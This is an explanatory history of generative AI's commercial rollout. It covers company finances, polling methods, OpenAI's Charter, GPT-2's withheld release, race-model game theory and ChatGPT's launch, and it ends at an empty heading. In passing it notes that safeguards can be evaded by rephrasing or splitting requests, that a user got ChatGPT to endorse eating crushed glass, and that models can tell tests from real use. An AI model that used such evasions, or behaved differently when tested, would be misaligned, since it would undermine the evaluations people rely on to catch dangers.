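# The commercial rollout of generative AI and public concern about its risks

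## Generative AI as a product, and how public worry about it is measured

Generative AI is software trained on large amounts of data to produce text, images, code or other content on request. Its mass rollout began in November 2022, when OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic followed with their own products. By early 2026 almost a billion people were using such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by more than 100 independent experts.

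Over the same years, several heads of these companies said publicly that the technology could do grave harm, possibly including human extinction, and polls found many people uneasy about it. People still disagree about whether the speed of the rollout caused the unease, why the executives gave their warnings and what effect they had, and how much the need to earn money has shaped the companies' safety work.

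### From training data to a released product

A generative model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. Developers do not write the model's abilities in by hand, which is one reason they cannot simply look up what a new model can do.

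Developers first collect text, images and audio from across the internet, then remove duplicates and some of the harmful material. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of these examples, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

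Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to typical requests. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and a scoring process rewards the better ones. The scores come from human preferences for ordinary conversation, while in mathematics and code a program can often check whether the answer is right. Teams alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

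AI developers build a product around a model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters that block some harmful requests and replies.

Building a capability and releasing it are separate decisions. In 2025, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. A company can also use a model internally without releasing it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such internal use among the things outsiders know least about. The distinction matters for any proposal to slow down, because a company could delay its launches while still building stronger models at full speed, or stop building and keep selling the models it has.

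Models reach people in several ways. The most familiar is the chat app, which companies fund through subscriptions and, more recently, advertising. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026 and said in August that they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year. Businesses more often use a paid programming interface (API), through which their own software sends requests to the model. A shop's customer service chatbot may use another company's model this way without the shopper knowing. Companies also add generative AI to products people already have, such as Microsoft's Copilot in office software or Meta's assistant in its messaging apps, so users may never have decided to try it.

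In all three cases the model stays on computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can patch or withdraw it. The remaining route is to release downloadable weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt. This benefits researchers and small firms, but the developer cannot recall the weights, users can strip out the safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors what they do with the model.

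### Why time is expensive

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the developer spends most of that before the first customer pays. Companies commit larger sums to computing capacity, which they book years ahead. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion of it due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its revenue in the latest quarter was $17 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments due within the year, and the company also has salaries to pay. Sales were still growing fast, so the likely outcome is better than this comparison suggests,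 but the plan depends heavily on growth that has not happened yet. An earlier draft of the company's prospectus put its computing contracts at $518 billion, and Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, described them as largely impossible to cancel.

Investors cover the gap between what these companies spend and what they take in. OpenAI expected its cash spending to exceed its cash receipts by $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had previously forecast, on revenue of about $35 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites The Information and the Financial Times for these figures, and adds that in early December OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round and had given investors more time. Anthropic raised money more easily, taking in more than $100 billion in November from its initial public offering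 (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

The two companies' results for July to September 2026, which Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, compares, look like this once the later figure for OpenAI's full operating loss is added:

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
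| Operating loss, including pay in shares | about $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

On an adjusted basis, which excludes items such as stock-based pay, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic made a profit.

Anthropic's reported revenue includes sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. The difference matters because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, found in the prospectus. The real gap between the two firms is probably smaller than $7 billion, but the published figures don't show by how much. "Annualised" revenue, which projects a recent sales pace over a full year, is even less reliable. OpenAI's was $50 billion in October,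 about $20 billion below earlier reports, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

A business that reaches a model through a programming interface can often switch to a rival's model with modest changes to its software. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% and OpenAI's by 18%, but a quarter later the two were growing at almost the same rate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), published in The Straits Times, attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, steep price cuts and a greater focus on software agents that automate work. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters through lower prices and discounts. This does not prove that customers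 moved from one firm to the other, since the whole market was growing. Still, advice from the analyst Harrison Rolfes suggests that customers are not yet locked in. Interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, he said Anthropic should win business customers quickly and embed itself so deeply in their work that switching becomes costly.

These facts make delay costly. Firms must pay for computing whether or not they have a new model on sale, and a rival's better or cheaper model can take the customers whose spending was supposed to cover those payments. The pressure differs from firm to firm. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could afford to wait longer than most. Firms also have some financial reasons for caution. Rolfes lists keeping users' trust among Anthropic's main hurdles, and Anthropic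 warned investors that staff who joined for its safety mission might leave if they thought the company was not living up to it.

### What happens before a release

Safety testing usually begins with threat modelling, in which staff work out how someone might misuse the model or how it might fail. Capability evaluations then test whether the model can do the dangerous things staff identified, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon or finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. Testers also attack the safeguards, for instance by rephrasing a forbidden request or breaking it into smaller steps, and both methods still sometimes work.

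Developers may release a model despite a worrying result. In 2025, several could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and released them with added safeguards.

Performance on these tests does not reliably predict what a model will do in ordinary use, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Test questions have sometimes leaked into the training data. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Some problems only appear with paying customers. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules.

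Two kinds of document record this work. A company publishes a system card (Google calls it a model card) with a model to report its safety tests and known limits. The card is the main evidence outsiders have, and the company being judged writes it. A safety framework comes earlier, covers more than one model, and sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of the contents remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law. Companies can also loosen their own frameworks, and some have.

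### Asking the public

Most evidence on public worry over AI comes from surveys, which recruit people in two main ways. For a probability sample, the pollster draws names or addresses at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, posts invitations to randomly chosen home addresses and repeatedly surveys the people who join its panel. The other method, an opt-in panel, is cheaper and faster. It takes volunteers, who may arrive through an advert or a website that pays for completed questionnaires.

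In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples, with 29,937 adults in all, for its study *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. It compared the answers with 28 facts known from government data, such as voting and smoking rates. The probability-based panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, the average errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points.

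Much of the error in opt-in samples seems to come from "bogus respondents", who click through without trying to answer truthfully and mostly choose "Yes". In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions, compared with only 1% or 2% in the probability panels. These respondents distort results most when a poll measures a rare belief. If 3% of the public hold an extreme view about AI, a few careless "yes" answers in every hundred could double the apparent figure.

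The case for probability samples has weakened somewhat since. Few people now agree to take part. Pew Research Center reported a cumulative response rate of 3% for a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, after accounting for people who ignored the invitation or later dropped out. The stated margin of error, plus or minus 1.6 points, covers only random sampling error, not differences between people who answer and those who don't. In 2021 all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, evidently because politically engaged people are also more likely to take surveys, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of actual turnout. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that readers can no longer use random recruitment to judge whether a survey is accurate. Both sides have an interest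 in the question, since Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of sample, and Pew runs its own panel.

However, Pew's researchers warned in May 2026 that opt-in surveys are increasingly vulnerable to fraud by AI (*Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*, 2026). On balance, probability samples still deserve more trust, particularly for young adults and unusual opinions. But the 2021 comparison tested facts about people's lives, and attitudes to AI can't be checked against government records.

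The wording of the question matters at least as much as the sample. The best-known American measure, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), is about general worry. It asks how, overall, "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel". Respondents can say they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The question does not ask what the concern is about or how strong it is, so someone annoyed by a helpline chatbot and someone who fears human extinction would give the same answer.

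Fear for jobs is distinct from general concern about AI. In the same survey, in June 2026, some 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, while 52% were more concerned than excited, so at least 19% of the sample expected job losses without being more concerned than excited. Questions about pace, such as whether AI is developing too fast, measure a different attitude, since a person may like the products but want them to arrive more slowly, or dislike them but doubt that slowing down would help.

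Answers to questions about extinction are the most sensitive to phrasing. Pollsters can ask whether AI could ever kill nearly everyone, how likely that is, or whether governments should make preventing it a priority. A person can say yes to the first and last without contradiction while thinking the chance is tiny.

Even the wording of a single survey question can change over time. When Pew first asked about concern and excitement about AI, in November 2021, the question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a sentence explaining that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do. Pew had dropped both the phrase and the explanation by December 2022, the month after ChatGPT appeared, so any difference between the two surveys' results could reflect the new wording as well as a change in opinion.

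## Before ChatGPT: promises not to race, and a model of why firms would (2015 to 2022)

Years before OpenAI had anything to sell, its founders warned that the profit motive could distort AI research. They set up a nonprofit and promised in writing not to race against a safer rival. They then turned to investors because the computing power they wanted would cost billions of dollars.

### A nonprofit meant to escape the profit motive

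Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, planned OpenAI during 2015. That May, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. So the founders planned to compete from the beginning, and hoped that doing so would make the race to develop AI safer.

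In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It argued that a leading laboratory without financial obligations could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Donors including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. It said it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code and would share any patents with the world.

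Openness and safety were already in some tension. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement the day it was made, including the statement that AI should be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words, but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". The founders discussed a firmer check in private. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

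The best-known promise came in the Charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

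The promise left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and close enough to success, and to settle the details case by case. It covered only the last stretch before AGI, so it did not limit competition over products in the years before. The Charter also committed OpenAI to competing for the lead, saying it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. Euronews (2026) reported that by April 2026 OpenAI's newly published principles no longer contained the promise to step aside.

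### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI's first public test of restraint came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write several coherent paragraphs on a topic the user chose, though it often took a few tries. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the full model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam and to impersonate others. OpenAI instead released a version about 8% of the size. Three of the seven people who signed the announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

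No major research group was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons, according to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019). Dario Amodei defended OpenAI's decision by pointing to social media, whose designers had not considered what their platforms might do to democratic debate. Many researchers were unconvinced, and some accused OpenAI of a media stunt. Sam Bowman of New York University thought the compromise slowed research without making anyone safer in the long run. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, said the risks were still very far away. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without evidence. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, thought OpenAI had done the right thing but explained it badly.

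People who worked on AI policy were mostly favourable, according to a review of the year by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They valued the attempt to set a norm before a dangerous model arrived, even if GPT-2 was not one. They disagreed with the critics partly because the critics were judging one modest model that others could copy, while they cared about the norm. The suspicion that warnings double as advertising returned on a much larger scale when executives began to talk about extinction.

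From May, OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, ending with the full model in November. By then, readers had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for a version half the size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. Yet OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This may have been because the model was never very dangerous or because the delay gave people time to prepare. Nine months of observation were not enough to tell which, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat.

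The experience did show how much one laboratory's restraint depends on what others do. Several outside researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to its staff. Some groups followed OpenAI's example. According to the timeline in OpenAI's six-month review, the company Hugging Face held back a large conversational model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute held back a model of their own. Others released models larger than GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished its own staged release. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which drew on 42 interviews with AI researchers, concluded that such controls were insecure because academic scientists customarily expect one another to share what they build.

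### Investors, and a second laboratory

A month after it announced GPT-2, OpenAI (2019) set up a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions it now expected to need for computing and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI repeated that it would merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing.

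Someone who invested $10 million could take out $1 billion before reaching the cap, and until then had the same reason as any other start-up investor to want OpenAI to win. OpenAI nevertheless described the cap as a safety measure. In a later essay, it said that limiting returns removed an incentive to pursue unlimited value and so risk deploying something catastrophic. OpenAI later removed the cap when it restructured.

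In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) wrote when it announced the deal that building a product was the obvious way to cover costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, told Fortune (2019) that this did not contradict OpenAI's original philosophy, because the company could license any given technology but did not have to. Microsoft would probably get some of its money back as payments for cloud computing.

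The following June, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, through a programming interface. Selling access while keeping the weights private avoided the main weakness of GPT-2's staged release, which had ended with the weights publicly available. It served both safety and revenue, but it also meant that OpenAI now had customers.

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In a 2024 interview, Amodei said the founders wanted to pursue their own vision of how to build AI carefully with people they trusted, and denied that the Microsoft deal caused the split, as outsiders often claim. The founders believed that useful safety research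 required frontier models, so Anthropic also needed large amounts of money and computing power. It trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research without releasing it. The immediate effect of the split was to add a strong team to the field, though Amodei still argued in 2026 that a careful competitor can raise the others' standards in a "race to the top".

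### Racing to the precipice

Two years before OpenAI was founded, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why an extra team might make the race more dangerous. In the model, each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

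A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins and succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team dislikes losing to that rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

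Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader works at safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*): the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the runner-up then gets 1 − *e*. Undercutting therefore pays only when

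*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *se* > Δ.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. It can raise its safety until *se* equals Δ, which gives

leader's safety = Δ / *e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would make winning worth 0.2 to it. Staying behind is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so it has nothing to gain. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The technology and the teams' abilities are the same in both cases, so the extra danger comes entirely from how much the runner-up minds losing.

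The Charter's promise makes sense in this model. A company that would stop and help a trustworthy rival has an *e* close to zero towards that rival, which lets the leader choose full safety. Investors raise *e* because they lose money when another company wins. In 2019, OpenAI restated the promise and brought in investors within the same few months.

The model's most surprising result is about information. Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. They then varied what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

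| What each team knows | *e* = 1, μ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know either team's capability can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result. It may well be ahead already, in which case the cut only adds danger. Once both teams can see that they are close, the runner-up knows exactly how small a cut would win, and the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. Ignorance is always safest in the model, but the order of the other two cases varies. In the right-hand column, publishing everyone's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own. The paper also warns that secrecy could get in the way of building trust, which would raise enmity. The result is therefore a poor argument for secrecy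 in general, though it does suggest that publishing rankings of nearly equal models may reduce safety.

### When safety pays

Other industries also reward speed, yet drug companies don't usually abandon their trials. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, considered why in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They thought the most likely reason was that unsafe drugs cost their makers money. Customers avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, a damaged reputation hurts later sales, courts award damages, and regulators can impose fines or block a sale. These pressures keep competing firms from cutting safety below a certain level, but the race model includes no customers, courts or regulators, and therefore no such limit.

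The floor holds only if the company knows how risky its product is, customers can find out and care, and the company expects to deal with them for long enough that its reputation matters. When the harm falls on bystanders, customers have little reason to punish the company, so liability or regulation has to give it a reason to be careful.

Askell and colleagues doubted that AI met these conditions well. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network, and its developers often can't predict how it will fail. A biased tool for assessing defendants harms them rather than the court that bought it. A large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay, and beyond that point the threat of damages stops growing. Regulators may lack the technical knowledge to write good rules, and companies can move abroad. If progress is very fast, all of these pressures may come too late.

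When outside pressure is too weak, companies that would all prefer more safety can still try to cooperate. Let *p* be the chance that a firm gives to its rival being careful. The firm does better by being careful itself when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *a* is its payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone cuts corners and *d* if both do. From this Askell and colleagues take five conditions that favour cooperation. Firms trust each other to be careful, they gain a lot from mutual care, they lose little if their care goes unreturned, they gain little from exploiting a careful rival, and they expect to suffer if everyone cuts corners.

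In a made-up example with *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, care is worth 3*p* and cutting corners 3*p* + 1, so no amount of trust is enough. If fines or lost customers reduce the exploitation payoff *c* from 4 to 2, cutting corners is worth *p* + 1, and care is better when *p* is above one half. Trust and outside pressure therefore support each other. Askell and colleagues drew a similar lesson from existing industry schemes. Observers generally rate the American nuclear operators' own inspection body above the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator with real sanctions backs the nuclear scheme.

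The three authors had an obvious interest in a theory under which a laboratory like theirs could compete responsibly, but they were candid about its weak points. They assumed that companies care only about profit, though they said they did not believe this and worried that the assumption could become self-fulfilling. They also noted that being first may be worth less than people think, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, companies have less reason to race and less need to cooperate.

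### What later models changed

In the 2013 model, the race happens once and teams choose their level of safety in a single step. *To regulate or not* (2019) spreads the race over many rounds, and in each one a safe developer pays an extra cost and moves more slowly than an unsafe one. The number of rounds left can vary, so the same choice can have different consequences in a short race and a long one. However, the danger in this model falls on the developer that takes the risk, so the model leaves out the shared disaster that worried Armstrong and colleagues.

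*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also assumes that a disaster would hit both firms, and it lets them observe each other. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. The risk comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both firms stop, and they continue to earn from what they have built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where further development would not be worthwhile even if its rival had stopped. A firm can stop there because it knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue.

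If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or if each thinks it too likely that the other would never stop, the race can continue forever and disaster becomes certain. Information therefore usually helps in this model, whereas it did harm in the 2013 one, because it is about whether a rival has stopped rather than how capable the rival is. But at middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, since each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei, who agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

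Newer work still suggests that having more competitors is dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts money from safety to speed. Past a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for laboratories to rush: speeding up improves a laboratory's chance of winning the commercial prize, and the laboratory bears only part of the extra danger it creates. Gan's main example follows three laboratories from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, and the chance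 is about 4%. Gan removes the two reasons in each possible order and averages the results, which attributes 65% of the difference to the prize. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead, the prize's share is 44%.

These numbers are illustrative rather than measured. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and chose the strength of the incentive to win so that the model would produce that behaviour. The conclusion most relevant to OpenAI's Charter, which depends less on the exact values, is that when one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partially, and the industry gains much less safety than it would from a rule that applied to all of them.

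*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from people. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind. Unsafe choices increased the participant's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, so taste for risk alone could not explain them. This supports the models' assumptions about psychology, but the participants were not running companies and could harm only themselves.

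### How real companies behaved in 2021 and 2022

Unlike the firms in these models, real firms sell products throughout the race instead of waiting for a prize at the end. A product that trails the leader can still do harm, whereas in the 2013 model only the winner's safety matters. Real firms also cannot directly measure a rival's level of safety, or even be sure of their own. And safety work does not always slow a firm down. Safety researchers had helped develop a technique for training models on human feedback, and in early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

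Some firms also have much more to lose than others. Google presented a fluent chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but did not release it to the public, citing the risk of false and offensive answers. In August 2022 it let a small number of people try a few restricted demonstrations. Google had good reason to be careful because its search engine depends on users' trust, much as Askell and colleagues would predict. Caution also had a drawback for Google, because two of LaMDA's engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had reportedly pressed for a release, left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI.

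Stability AI, a young start-up, had no such reputation to protect. In August 2022 it released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. Anyone with a good home graphics card could run it and switch off its filter for sexual and violent pictures. OpenAI had been admitting users to its own image generator, DALL-E 2, from a waiting list since the spring. It dropped the list five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out. OpenAI said better safeguards had made this possible, and the timing alone can't show that competition was the reason. But a waiting list protects the public less when a rival model is free to download.

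Meta's experience that November showed how concern for reputation can lead a company to withdraw a product after release. Its researchers put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and meant to help scientists write and find information. Users got it to produce confident nonsense with invented references, and after about three days of ridicule Meta took the demonstration down, though researchers could still download the model. The criticism worked quickly because anyone could see the faults, which would not be true of a hidden flaw or a slow harm. Less than two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made up facts and references, and left it online.

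## ChatGPT and the rush to answer it (November 2022 to March 2023)

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and its staff expected only modest interest. The chatbot ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. By the end of March 2023, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had begun offering their own chatbots, and OpenAI had released a much stronger model, GPT-4.

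### Two weeks to launch

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted users' feedback to learn about ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses. It called this approach "iterative deployment", meaning that the developer uses what it learns from each release to make the next one safer. It also warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers or complied with harmful requests.

Insiders also described a competitive motive. Current and former OpenAI employees told Kevin Roose of The New York Times, in a column reproduced by Picciano (2023) in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out. In mid-November 2022 its executives changed their minds, partly because some feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and gave staff two weeks to release one. A June 2026 Reuters article, carried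 in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, identifies the rival as Anthropic. Four people told Reuters that rumours of a chatbot there had led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to order the rush.

Both accounts rely on anonymous sources. Staff who spoke on the record, in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), put more weight on the belief of Altman and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman that it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Some colleagues had wanted to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product, but Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early release. Schulman and Altman's belief explains why OpenAI would release an imperfect chatbot, but not the two-week deadline. Fear of a rival explains the deadline, so competition probably decided the timing.

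Most of the system already existed, but it had not been tested for security weaknesses, so the team spent much of the two weeks attacking it to find them. On launch day, a user got ChatGPT to write about the health benefits of crushed glass, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*.

If the Reuters account is right, Anthropic did not slow OpenAI down by holding Claude back, because a rumour that the chatbot existed was enough to make OpenAI hurry. This can happen in the 2013 race model, where a team may cut precautions once it learns that a rival is close.

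### How fast it spread

In an internal poll, most OpenAI employees guessed that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users. It passed a million within five days. Altman tried to calm the excitement by publicly calling the product "incredibly limited." When Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, tweeted in December that ChatGPT had two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet. People familiar with his views told Roose that Altman feared a regulatory backlash and inflated expectations of later models.

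The best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth, 100 million users by January 2023, was an estimate from outside OpenAI. Heaven (2023), in *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from*, credited it to "some estimates". The software developer Simon Willison traced it to SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, thought a figure from Roose's sources, over 30 million users after two months, was much more reliable. Even that was exceptionally fast, as Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million.

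Surveys give a better measure of how far the technology spread through the population. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI in August 2024, using questions modelled on earlier government surveys about computers and the internet. They started the clock for each technology at its first mass-market version, which for the personal computer was the IBM PC and for generative AI was ChatGPT. The results in the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) were:

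| | Personal computer | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | August 1981 | April 1995 | November 2022 |
| Early adoption | 20% after three years | About 20% after two years | 39.4% after almost two years |
| Time to reach about 40% | About 12 years | About 5 years | Almost 2 years |

The economists' current data show a higher figure for August 2024, 44.6%. Adoption had reached 61.8% by the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. Among people with jobs, 45.2% were using generative AI for work.

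The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of generative AI. Deming pointed out in the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs* (2024) that people already had the computers and internet connections they needed, whereas early personal computers were expensive. ChatGPT was also free to try. The AI figures come from an online survey, whose respondents may adopt new software sooner than others, while the early internet figures include children and pensioners. These differences are probably too small to reverse the ranking, but they make the exact size of the lead uncertain.

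"Adoption" also includes occasional use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that only a quarter of users in 2026 said they used generative AI every day. That would be about 15% of working-age adults. Public concern about AI had also risen by August 2023, so fast adoption does not show that people were comfortable with the technology.

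### Google changes its mind about risk

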